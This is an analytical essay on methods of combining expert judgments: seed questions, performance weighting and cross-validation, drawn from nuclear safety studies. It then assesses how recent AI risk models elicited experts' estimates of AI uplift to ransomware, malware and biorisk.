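No approach worked on the soil panel. Cooke and Goossens re-analysed the data, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to the small number of experts and bad luck. If the seed questions were independent, bad luck with the answers alone is very unlikely to explain it, because well-chosen ranges would score that low only about once in 10,000 tries. The four experts may have been an unlucky choice, or the 31 questions may have been ones that soil scientists tend to get wrong together.

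Even so, the joint study used equal weights for its official distributions. The organisers chose equal weights for the whole programme partly because its purpose was not to compare weighting schemes, and one of their main reasons was to keep every modelling perspective in the result. They collected the seed answers so that others could apply performance weighting later. Goossens and Cooke report that performance weighting gave narrower combined judgements for dispersion and deposition. The wet-deposition scores in the table do not match this, because the equally weighted distributions have the higher information score.

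### Same wind, different release

An expert who underestimates how widely the wind spreads a harmless gas will probably make the same mistake about a radioactive one, because the same physical process spreads both. This is the strongest reason to trust the weights in these studies. Researchers couldn't test the target questions directly, because nobody is allowed to contaminate the countryside for an experiment, but they could study the process in other experiments. Cooke and Goossens describe the general situation as one in which distance, time or temperature prevents measurement of the target, but measurements at another scale are possible.

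The dike study mentioned earlier also worked this way. Its seed questions were about how far measured water levels differed from predictions when the water was roughly 2 metres above the baseline. The target questions were about the same difference at levels above 3.5 metres, when a dike is in danger.

Even in these favourable cases, the measured deposition velocities came from different combinations of substance, wind speed, particle size and surface than the target questions specified. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that they had no direct proof that good performance on the seed questions carries over to the target questions. That is much easier to assume about wind than about a ransomware crew, which picks its victims and changes its methods when those victims improve their defences.

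### Where the measurements ran out

The joint study asked only about what happens after radioactive material has escaped. NUREG-1150 had to deal with what happens before that, inside a failing reactor, where there is little measured data for seed questions. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a conference paper on the NUREG-1150 method, explains that many of these phenomena are too rare or too severe for anyone to settle the questions about them. A laboratory can heat a piece of pipe until it breaks, but whether the pipe in a real plant breaks before the vessel does depends on the steam, the melting core and the metal together. An expert might do well on questions about the pipe and still be wrong about the order of events.

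Long-term health effects posed another difficulty, because no experiment comes close to the target questions. A typical one asked how many of 100 million people would die of cancer over their lifetimes if each received a certain dose of radiation within one minute. For thyroid cancer, the panel's 90% range for the risk of death per unit of dose ran from about 7 in 100 million to 7 in 100. That is a factor of a million, the widest range among the examples that Goossens and Cooke print. The organisers left out hereditary disease because they saw no adequate way to assess a large part of it.

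The 2008 list of studies with seed questions includes neither the panel on late health effects nor the panel on radiation from material deposited on the ground, and Cooke and Goossens give no reason for either absence. The second is surprising because that panel relied mostly on observations from the Chernobyl accident, so measurements were available. Its experts may have known those measurements too well for the analysts to use them as a test.

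Seed questions can fail even when the answers exist and the experts don't know them. For a study of orbital debris, analysts asked experts how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the real numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count this as an unsuccessful choice of seed questions because the experts knew nothing relevant about individual years. The target questions concerned the flow of debris over the next ten years, and it is hard to see how remembering the number for a particular year would help with that.

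### Why earthquake specialists do not score their experts

The best-known alternative also comes from nuclear safety. To build a reactor, engineers need to know how strongly the ground might shake at the site, and specialists disagree about which models to use. In 1997 the NRC published guidance on this problem by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Under this approach, the experts work through the same data together, present their models and defend them against criticism from colleagues. They answer no seed questions and normally receive equal weights at the end.

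The purpose is to represent the views of the whole scientific community, including people outside the panel, so equal weighting is only a default. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage of the guidance about a panel of five in which one member holds an unusual view. Giving that view a fifth of the weight would exaggerate its support in the field, and the guidance suggests that a hundredth might be more appropriate.

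For that purpose, scoring experts makes little sense. If half of all seismologists favour a model, an accurate picture of the field gives it about half the weight, however well or badly its supporters do on ten seed questions. Discussion can also correct mistakes before the final answers are in. If an expert has misread a question or missed an important set of recordings, a colleague can point this out. Under the classical model, the same expert might lose all weight, and whatever else he knew would hardly count.

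Cooke and Goossens accept that this is a legitimate goal, which they call a census, but they think safety decisions usually need something else. An engineer wants to know how hard the ground will shake, and the range of opinion among seismologists helps only if the opinions are roughly right. In the dry-deposition panel, for example, the equally weighted distribution was too low on 13 of 14 measurements. The expert who scored 0.52 must have given higher medians on several of those questions. If few others in the field had agreed with that expert, a census would have reduced the weight of the panel's best performer.

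Cooke and Goossens also answer the worry that weighting experts by score is unfair, with what they call rational consensus. Everyone involved agrees on the procedure before seeing the results, including how the analyst will score the experts and combine their answers. Nobody has to adopt the outcome as a personal belief, but anyone who then rejects it has to say what was wrong with the procedure. Cooke and Goossens report that experts have overwhelmingly supported being scored, though sponsors sometimes expect them to resent being marked like schoolchildren.

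The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Cooke and Goossens have no scientific objection to equal weights if the combined distribution does acceptably well on the seed questions. By that standard, equal weights would have been acceptable for the dispersion panel, where the score was 0.15, but not for either kind of deposition. Seed questions are therefore useful even to an analyst who does not plan to weight experts by them.

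Cooke and Goossens expect that analysts will rarely be unable to find suitable seed questions. They reason that a subject with real experts must have some relevant measurements, even if the quantity of interest is not among them. If performance on the available questions has no bearing on the targets, they say, rational consensus is impossible, and the analyst should instead use a census or a panel that balances the interested parties.

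## Whether weighting by seed questions improves estimates

The nuclear scores don't show whether performance weighting helps on new questions, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and test the result. A fair test needs questions that were not used to set the weights. Researchers have built such tests from the stored answers of hundreds of experts.

### Most experts score badly

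*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) combines 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. If all the experts had stated their uncertainty correctly, only about one in twenty would have scored that low. An earlier manuscript of the same work, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), reports that most studies still had one or two experts above 0.05.

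Reputation does not seem to identify the experts who forecast well. Cooke reports in Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. But low individual scores are not enough to decide how to combine the experts, because an average of bad distributions can be good, as it was for the early-health panel.

### Holding some questions back

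The standard test is cross-validation. With ten seed questions, the analyst sets two aside, computes the experts' weights from the other eight, and uses those weights to combine the experts' answers to the two held-back questions. The analyst scores the combined answers, repeats this for all 45 possible pairs, and averages the scores. The analyst also scores equal weighting on the same pairs. The experts don't have to answer any more questions.

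In 2008, Clemen compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 14 studies, holding back one question at a time. Performance weighting did better in nine of them, and a result at least that good would happen about one time in five if the two methods were equally good. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?* (2021), Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke object that Clemen did not justify his choice of studies and that holding back single questions biases the test.

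The malware analyst from the earlier example shows how the bias arises. His 90% ranges missed six of the ten answers. If the held-back question is one he missed, his statistical accuracy on the other nine is about 0.0085. If it is one he got right, his accuracy on the other nine is 0.0007. His score is therefore about 13 times higher in the rounds where his range misses the held-back answer. Some of this bias remains however the questions are divided, but it works against performance weighting, so it is unlikely to explain the favourable results that came later.

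Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) split the seed questions in every possible way into one set for computing weights and another for testing them. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* shows their results for 62 studies, and Marti and colleagues report that performance weighting did significantly better than equal weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017) applied the same code to 33 newer studies, with 320 experts and 369 seed questions. They settled on using 80% of the questions to set the weights, because with fewer the weights no longer resemble those of the full study. Cooke reports that when only eight of the 16 seed questions in a study of the volcano Vesuvius were used to set the weights, the product of statistical accuracy and information was 0.23 for performance weighting and 0.38 for equal weighting.

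Cooke and colleagues extended the 80% test to all 49 studies. Performance weighting had a higher product than equal weighting in 42 of them, and its product was typically 1.63 times as high. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would come out ahead in that many studies about once in 5 million tries.

The gain from performance weighting came from narrower distributions, not better statistical accuracy. On the held-back questions, statistical accuracy averaged 0.54 with equal weighting and 0.43 with performance weighting, while perfectly calibrated ranges would average about 0.5. These results give a modeller who mainly fears missing the true value little reason to prefer performance weighting. It is more useful to someone whose equally weighted ranges are too wide to support a decision.

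Even these averages are less informative than they seem, because two questions are a very weak test. On all ten questions, the incident responder's statistical accuracy was about 460 times the malware analyst's. When they are scored on every possible pair of questions instead, her average is 0.50 and his is 0.20, a ratio of only 2.5. A combination with badly chosen ranges could therefore get a fairly good average in cross-validation. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this loss of statistical power, which is one reason they also use the random expert test described below.

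Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors, including Mazzuchi, who worked on both the 2014 test and the later ones. Other groups have written their own cross-validation code, but Cooke found that the scores in one such paper differed widely from the published ones, and that six of its 28 studies did not clearly match any in the database. He also found that another group's code chose the cutoff incorrectly. According to Cooke, only Eggstaff and colleagues report checking their code against the Excalibur software. These are serious faults, but Cooke invented the method, and it would be more reassuring if someone else had found them. The experts' answers are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

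### How much closer the best guesses get

The classical model gives experts no credit for a median that is close to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues checked whether performance weighting also improves best guesses. Their benchmark was the simplest method available, an equally weighted average of the experts' medians. For each question, they divided the benchmark's error by another method's error. They then took the geometric mean of these ratios, which keeps a few enormous errors from dominating the result. This matters because, according to *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026), errors in experts' point forecasts appear to be very fat-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far from rare.

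The manuscript and the published article give different improvements over the benchmark:

| Method | 2019 manuscript | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Average the medians with performance weights | 43% | – |
| Average the distributions with equal weights, then take the median | 29% | 46% |
| Average the distributions with performance weights, then take the median | 58% | 65% |

To compare performance weighting with equal weighting, the manuscript's 29% should be compared with 58%, not with its 43%. The 43% and 29% differ in more than the weighting, because one is for averaging medians and the other for averaging distributions.

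An improvement of 65% means that the benchmark's error is typically 1.65 times the error of the better method. The better method therefore reduces error by about 39%, not by 65% as the article says.

Dividing 1.65 by 1.46 isolates the effect of the weights. When the analyst averages distributions in both cases, the error is typically 13% larger under equal weighting than under performance weighting. (The manuscript's figures imply 22%.) More than half of the improvement over the benchmark therefore comes from averaging distributions, which requires no seed questions. Even the 13% may overstate the benefit of performance weighting, since this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to measure the errors. Performance weighting put 94 of 569 medians within 10% of the true value, compared with 81 for equal weighting.

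Averaging experts' medians does poorly because a few very high guesses can pull up the average, though they barely move the median of a combined distribution. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, while the medians of both combined distributions, with and without performance weights, were close to 200.

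### Are the differences only luck?

Experts with high scores may have been lucky in the questions they got. One may have read about the subject of question 3 the week before, and another may have lost concentration at question 7. If luck explains all the differences in scores, it should not matter which expert gave which answer.

Marti and colleagues tested this idea, which they call the random expert hypothesis. For each seed question, they randomly assigned the real experts' answers to an equal number of imaginary experts, so each imaginary expert had a mixture of different people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of 44 studies and compared the real panel's scores with those of the imaginary panels.

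If some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling answers among them spreads the bad answers over everyone. Very high and very low scores become rarer, and the average statistical accuracy usually falls. In 20 of the 49 studies in the later set, the real panel's average was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck alone.

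The result varied across studies. In the Great Lakes study of invasive species, the real panel's average beat all 1,000 scrambled panels. In a study of how increases in IQ would affect earnings in India, the real panel's average beat only about 2% of the scrambled panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of the 49 studies.

The evidence that scores reflect more than chance is also stronger for bad experts than for good ones. Shuffled panels reproduced the lowest scores less readily than the highest. In the 17 studies where experts gave five quantiles per question instead of three, the best expert's score was not significantly better than the best scores in the shuffled panels. Seed questions thus seem more reliable for deciding whom to leave out than for ranking those who remain, which fits Hanea and Nane's advice not to read much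 into differences between good scores.

The shuffling test cannot distinguish a lasting lack of skill from a temporary problem, such as an expert being tired all day. Either may lead to poor answers on every question, and shuffling breaks up both patterns. A low weight is still appropriate if the expert answers the target questions that same day, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse the scores in a later study.

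Cooke and colleagues go further, arguing that equal weighting can be as good as performance weighting only if the differences between experts are random, so evidence against randomness is also evidence against equal weighting. This does not follow, because experts may differ consistently while their errors still cancel in an average, or ten questions may measure the differences too roughly to give useful weights. Performance weighting needs lasting differences to work, but testing whether it does still requires comparing the combined estimates.

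### From seed questions to target questions

All of these tests use seed questions, never target questions. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarises a dispute between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe, over whether performance on seed questions carries over to target questions. The critics argue that seed questions mainly reward skill at stating probabilities, so someone who knows little about the field but admits it could outscore an overconfident specialist. They see no reason to expect that advantage to carry over. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward good calibration, not knowledge, and he sees no reason why calibration wouldn't carry over.

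The information score only partly resolves the critics' objection. It lowers the weight of an expert who knows little and gives wide ranges, but statistical accuracy usually affects the weight more.

Cooke's reply also needs a limit, because calibration in one subject does not always carry over to another. Colson and Cooke report that almanac questions fail to predict performance in an expert's own field, which would be surprising if calibration were a general trait. Mellers and colleagues found people who did consistently well at predicting world events in forecasting tournaments, which could suggest a more general skill. But Rae and Alexander point out that the tournament questions leaned heavily towards politics, so the winners may simply have known more about politics.

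An analyst therefore cannot substitute general-knowledge questions when seed questions from the field run out. The evidence for performance weighting is also strongest when the seed questions resemble the target questions as closely as they resemble each other. In cross-validation, the questions used to set the weights and those used to test them always come from the same set of seed questions. Applying the weights to target questions is a much larger step.

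### When a few questions decide the expert

The 2018 ice sheet study had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. In the cross-validation, Cooke and colleagues held back three questions at a time, which gave 560 sets of 13 for computing weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which three questions were held back. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method, but not any particular set of weights.

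Relying on one person is uncomfortable, but performance weighting did best in the studies where it gave a single expert all the weight. In those studies, the product of the two scores was typically 2.0 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the other studies. The quality of the best expert mattered most. The ratio was 2.1 when that expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 otherwise.

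A simple argument for keeping more experts is that averaging their guesses can reduce error. If one expert guesses 20%, another guesses 50% and the true figure is 30%, their average of 35% is closer than either guess. Rae and Alexander explain that averaging helps in this way whenever the guesses fall on both sides of the truth. If all the guesses are too high, averaging does no better than picking an expert at random, and finding the best one would help. The modeller doesn't know beforehand which situation applies. But when nobody on the panel has a high score, the expected gain from picking the top scorer is small, and relying on that one person is harder to justify.

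Cooke responds to the complaint about discarded experts by arguing that zero weight is not a rejection, because the experts who keep their weight already cover what the others would have contributed. The analyst can check this by removing a top expert and seeing how much the result changes. This check is essential when a single expert has all the weight.

Because the weights are so sensitive, whoever chooses the seed questions also influences which experts count, perhaps unknowingly. More questions reduce this influence. Across the 49 studies, real panels tended to differ more clearly from scrambled ones when there were more seed questions (rank correlation 0.40). Analysts can also let others challenge their choice of questions before the experts answer. In the ice sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions.

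### Doubts from safety research

Rae and Alexander question whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents at all. They reviewed research from several disciplines and found little evidence that experts estimate risk more accurately than other people. In one study they cite, insurance underwriters judged death rates only slightly better than the public did, although the underwriters regularly worked with such figures. On questions whose answers nobody knew until later, the research they review found that experts were no more accurate than other people but gave narrower ranges. People learn to estimate well by finding out when they were wrong, which they can seldom do when accidents are rare.

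Rae and Alexander also found no evidence that complicated ways of combining expert opinions beat a simple average. For example, more than 30 papers on shipping accidents fed expert opinions into networks of conditional probabilities, but none showed that this made the estimates more accurate.

Rae and Alexander do not discuss the cross-validation studies, which offer the kind of evidence they found missing elsewhere. But those studies cover quantities that were eventually measured, and the critique is about accidents too rare for that. Both sides agree that only past performance can identify a good estimator. Rae and Alexander argue that there is too little of it to judge estimators of rare, severe events, while Cooke would use their record on related quantities.

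Rae and Alexander suggest that analysts describe risks and the evidence for them instead of treating expert numbers as measurements. A modeller who has to multiply probabilities still needs numbers, but can use their distinction between kinds of question. They find it plausible that experts have an advantage where the causes are local and well understood, as when an engineer calculates whether a structure will bear its load. They contrast predicting how a given amount of carbon dioxide will affect temperature with predicting how governments will respond to climate change. Some steps in a ransomware attack resemble the first problem, for example whether a piece of code will run on a certain system. Whether the defenders notice in time and how the attackers react are closer to the second, and a specialist's technical knowledge helps less with those questions.

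## How recent AI risk models elicit uplift and success probabilities

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has twice asked cybersecurity experts for numbers that nobody can check directly. It first ran a short workshop on a single attack step, and later ran a much longer study of a whole ransomware scenario. It took more care in the second over the wording of the questions and the time for discussion, but both times it gave every expert's estimates the same weight.

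### One parameter, two panels

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts about one step in an attack on a large US company. A cybercrime group has already got in through targeted phishing emails and now has to build and deploy malware. The organisers told the experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without a language model, a figure that professional forecasters had estimated for another study. The experts then estimated the group's chance of success if it could use a language model that could solve a particular exercise but none harder.

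The exercises came from Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team needed for each one. The organisers picked five related to attack and malware, with fastest times from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. To keep the question simple, the experts assumed that the group could get past any safeguards on the model.

SaferAI invited 20 people and eleven accepted, but two had to cancel and two left after the first hour. Another two had misunderstood the question, so the organisers dropped their answers. That left five people for the three hardest exercises and seven for the two easiest.

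The experts worked in two panels during a two-hour online workshop. For each exercise, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a percentage, five minutes to discuss, and two and a half minutes to revise the percentage. They gave no ranges, so the classical model could not have tested their statistical accuracy from these answers.

These are the averages of the revised answers:

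| Hardest exercise the model can solve | Time of the fastest human team | Panel A | Panel B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

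The gap averages 16.6 percentage points. For a model that can solve Frog WAF, panel A expects nearly three times as many successes as without AI, while panel B expects about one and a half times as many. If nothing else in the risk model changed, the damage estimates would differ in the same proportion.

Panel A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Panel B, by contrast, argued that a hacking exercise is a neat, isolated problem, whereas building real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. It also considered using a language model well to be a rare skill.

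The organisers had put colleagues on different panels and included members from the public and private sectors on each, but had not sorted people by opinion. Discussion then brought the answers within each panel closer together. On Just Another Pickle Jail, panel A's answers ran from 40% to 60% at first and from 55% to 60% after revision, while the gap between the two panels' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. After such a discussion, five answers probably carry less information than five independent opinions.

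The five answers for Frog WAF average 58%, which is at least 11 points away from any of them. The average also depends on how many members happened to stay on each panel. Panel A had three left and panel B had two. If those numbers had been reversed and each panel's average had stayed the same, the overall average would have been about 51%.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues report that the language models of the time raised the success probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. They acknowledge that the experts disagree about what hacking exercises imply for real attacks, and argue that more exercises would therefore not settle the disagreement. They recommend measuring the attack steps more directly, for example in trials that compare people working with and without AI.

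Experts at the workshop also wanted details that the question left out: how well defended the company was, how long the group had, how good the group was at using language models, and whether the model solved the exercise once or reliably. Some felt inclined to keep raising their answers because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

### Fifty estimates for one scenario

Murray, Quarks and colleagues dealt with several of these problems in the later study. They gave the experts weeks instead of minutes, asked for ranges, and defined what it means for a model to be able to solve a task. The study covers nine scenarios, which run from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Human experts estimated the uplift parameters for only one of them, in which ransomware crews of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the modellers used simulated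 experts, which are language models instructed to answer as specialists, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

The modellers set the baseline parameters themselves, using news reports, government and police data, and figures from security companies, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. One specialist then reviewed each model, and the modellers usually accepted the changes they suggested.

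Murray, Barrett and colleagues tested one of these reviewers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities he was due to assess, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was reading critically. But they compared his reaction with their own figures, which may be wrong, so the test could not show how accurate he was.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks to choose risk indicators. They rejected most, often because the questions were multiple-choice or a language model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Each parameter depends on one of the two. Neither tests whether an AI system can trick people into giving away access, so for steps that involve deception, the modellers could only use a technical exercise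 as a rough sign of the system's general ability.

The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they estimated the value of each parameter if that task were the hardest the AI system could solve. The organisers encouraged them to consider the broader abilities such a system would have, not just the skills the task required. When estimating the number of crews and attempts, this meant considering whether AI might attract less skilled newcomers. For success probabilities, they had to consider which defences would keep working however capable the system became.

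For each estimate, the experts gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They chose their own level of confidence instead of giving a range for a fixed level of 90%. This format comes from the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), whose developers recommend the format as a way to reduce overconfidence.

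In the IDEA procedure, experts answer on their own, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers on their own. They do not have to agree. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings, share evidence and make the experts think again. In the ransomware study, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons.

In each round, the modellers asked each expert for 50 estimates, covering ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. This came to 200 numbers, plus written reasons. To limit the work, they did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. The workload was still heavy, and nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part.

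Ten seed questions would have increased the number of estimates in one round by a fifth, a modest addition to the work these experts had already agreed to do. Finding ten suitable questions is probably harder than getting people to answer them.

Even with weeks to think, experts can misread the conditions they are meant to assume when answering a question. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware study with simulated experts and found a systematic gap between the simulated and human answers. They traced it to ambiguity about the conditions for one of the estimates. After they clarified the instructions and reran the question, the estimates became consistent.

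This ambiguity can have a large effect. The ransomware model's baseline success probabilities for the first three steps are 60%, 50% and 70%, each given success in the step before, so 21% of attempts get through all three. An expert who agrees with these values but thinks the third question asks for the share of all attempts that get through the third step will answer 21% instead of 70%. Multiplying the three numbers then gives 6%, because the calculation counts the earlier failures twice. Giving this expert a low weight would be a poor remedy, since the expert misread the question but was right about the probabilities. Discussion can fix this sort of error, but seed questions may not.

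### From nine experts to one distribution

The modellers next turned each expert's four answers into a distribution. For probabilities they used the beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Suppose an expert's best guess is 60%, with 85% confidence in a plausible range of 40% to 80%. A beta distribution with the numbers 7 and 5 fits these answers, because it peaks at 60% and puts 85% of its probability between 40% and 80%.

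Murray, Quarks and colleagues treat the best guess as the peak of the distribution, not its median, because earlier research suggests that people tend to report the value they find most likely. The classical model needs the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which the modeller can read off the fitted curve. In this example they are about 35%, 59% and 80%. Modellers could therefore still score experts on seed questions using the four-answer format.

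For quantities such as the number of crews, the modellers used a related curve, the PERT distribution. It has a lowest value a, a highest value b and a peak m, and its mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the curve runs from 1 to 40 crews with a peak at 10, the mean is 13.5, which is above the best guess because the range extends much further up than down. Estimates of expected damage therefore depend heavily on the experts' upper limits, which are probably the hardest part of the range to judge.

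To combine the experts' estimates, a computer repeatedly picks one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability, draws a value for every parameter from that person's distributions, and calculates the damage. After many repetitions, the results form an equally weighted average of the nine experts' distributions of damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe the same rule in their method, saying that the simulation picks experts "uniformly".

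The modellers keep each expert's answers together, rather than averaging the experts' distributions question by question, so that an expert who is consistently optimistic about attackers stays that way throughout the calculation. Suppose one expert gives 80% for each of two attack steps and another gives 20% for each. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives success probabilities of 64% and 4%, which average 34%. Averaging the answers for each step first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. Keeping the answers together is sensible, but it also gives a consistently optimistic expert more influence over the expected damage.

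In the human results for the ransomware scenario, the mean simulated damage lies above the middle half of the values, so at least three quarters of the draws were below the mean and a minority of very high ones pulled it up. The high draws may come from one or two experts or from long upper tails that many of them share. If eight experts' answers implied damage of $100 million and the ninth's implied $2 billion, the average would be $311 million, more than three times what most of the panel expected. A modeller would want to know whether the ninth expert's ranges can be trusted, but equal weighting gives that expert a weight of one ninth either way.

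Murray, Barrett and colleagues offer aids to experts who are not used to giving probabilities, including "simple calibration exercises" and advice on forecasting. Such exercises usually ask people for ranges on questions with known answers and then show them how often they were right. In this method the exercises serve as training. An expert who learns from them may well give better ranges but gets no more weight than one who learns nothing, because the simulation picks every expert equally often.

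The IDEA procedure doesn't require this. Its last step is to combine the revised answers mathematically, and a modeller could use weights from seed questions to do that. Anca Hanea, who explained the classical model with Tina Nane, also co-wrote the practical guide to IDEA that SaferAI followed.

### Checking experts against each other

Murray, Quarks and colleagues had no known answers to check the experts against, so they instead used the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the expert's distance from the group. This correlation does not measure accuracy. They suggest that low values, such as one expert's 0.08, may come from people who are consistently overconfident or underconfident.

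The correlation cannot show that either, because it is a rank correlation and depends only on the order of an expert's ranges from narrowest to widest. If an expert made every range ten times narrower, the correlation would stay the same. The incident responder could therefore get the same value as the overconfident malware analyst.

Mixing units could also distort the result. Estimates of damage in dollars have wider ranges than estimates of success probability, and lie further from the group's average, because the numbers are bigger. If all of an expert's answers went into one calculation without rescaling, this alone would produce a positive correlation between the two.

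Comparing experts can still be informative when it shows where they disagree. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of crews or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while that about probabilities stayed roughly the same.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference is arithmetic. A success probability of 60% can rise by two thirds at most, since it cannot exceed 100%, but 10 crews could become 15 or 500. The risk model still multiplies all its factors, so relying on the wrong expert is likely to distort the result most in the parameters with the largest spread. Seed questions only about success rates would not show which experts are good at estimating how many criminals a new tool will attract.

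The modellers also found answers that seemed odd regardless of the true values. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, which would mean the AI system had made the attackers worse off. Another gave the same answer for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. These answers may be mistakes or considered views, and a modeller can ask the expert which they are. But an expert whose answers show no such oddities can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

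### Broader questions and larger panels

Other modellers have asked experts to extrapolate less, or have asked far more of them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe two models from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Luca Righetti modelled bioterrorism, and John Halstead and Righetti modelled computer worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. Both models start from a hypothetical benchmark or trial result and estimate how much the risk would rise if that result occurred.

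In the bioterrorism model, for example, the condition is that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The question is how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. (The Forecasting Research Institute put similar conditions to experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, where the median expert's estimate for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year.)

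An increase in what students can do is much closer to the harm than a score on a hacking exercise is to a ransomware attack. This removes much of what divided SaferAI's two panels, who could not agree on how solving exercises related to practical work. But someone still has to estimate how many people with the ability would want to use it, and how often they would succeed outside a laboratory. A trial could show whether the condition holds, but not whether the estimate of the epidemic risk was right.

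The largest panel is in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026), an MIT-led Delphi study that questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. The experts rated 24 AI risks and said which parts of society were most vulnerable and who should be responsible for dealing with the risks. The results on MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* include the experts' probability distributions for the severity of harm and their mean probabilities of catastrophe.

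A large panel helps with random errors. If the experts' errors were independent, the average of 272 answers would have about one fifth as much random error as the average of nine. But if most of the experts share a mistaken assumption, adding more experts does not correct it. The nuclear panel on dry deposition had this problem.

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What the experts estimated | Experts | Combination | Check on the estimates |
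|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, malware | Success probability of one attack step at five levels of AI capability | 7, of whom 5 answered for the hardest exercises | Average with equal weights | Comparison of two panels |
| Murray, Quarks and colleagues, ransomware | Ten parameters at five levels of AI capability | 9 | Simulation that picks each expert equally often | Width of ranges against distance from the group |
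| Murray, Quarks and colleagues, eight other scenarios | The same kinds of parameters | 5 simulated experts | Equal weights | Review by one human specialist |
| Saeri and colleagues, 24 AI risks | Probability of harm at different levels of severity | 272 | Panel means | Revision over three rounds |

None of these checks compares an expert's estimate with a known answer, and none of the combinations uses performance weighting.

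Lorenz and Fritz come closest to the classical model. Besides the two SaferAI studies, they repeated the ice sheet study, whose human experts had answered 16 seed questions. They combined the simulated experts' estimates using only the equal-weight version of Cooke's method. Separately, they tested the simulated experts by asking them to predict benchmark scores that were already known. Human experts could take such a test too, if they had not seen the scores.

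### Many narrow estimates or one direct one

SaferAI's experts estimated an attack step by step, whereas MIT's gave probabilities for whole categories of harm. It isn't obvious which approach gives better numbers. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the option of less detailed estimates. One of the modellers replied that this would make the estimates depend more on each expert's own picture of the world. Experts already interpret very narrow questions differently, the modeller wrote, and with a broad question each might imagine a very different scenario without anybody noticing.

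Murray, Barrett and colleagues also give arguments against splitting a question into steps. An expert may have a good idea of how often state hackers get into a certain kind of network without being able to say how often each technique works. Splitting the question then forces the modeller to list the techniques, and the list will miss some. They also worry that experts who estimate narrow steps will each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so the product of their estimates may describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole. They argue that a direct question avoids this because every expert estimates the same outcome.

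The modellers have used the same concern, that experts imagine different things, to argue both for and against narrow questions. Both arguments have some merit. Experts asked for the yearly risk of an AI-enabled ransomware disaster may disagree about what counts as one, while experts asked about a single step may agree on its definition but assume different events before it. A modeller can reduce either problem by describing the scenario in more detail, which the malware workshop showed was necessary.

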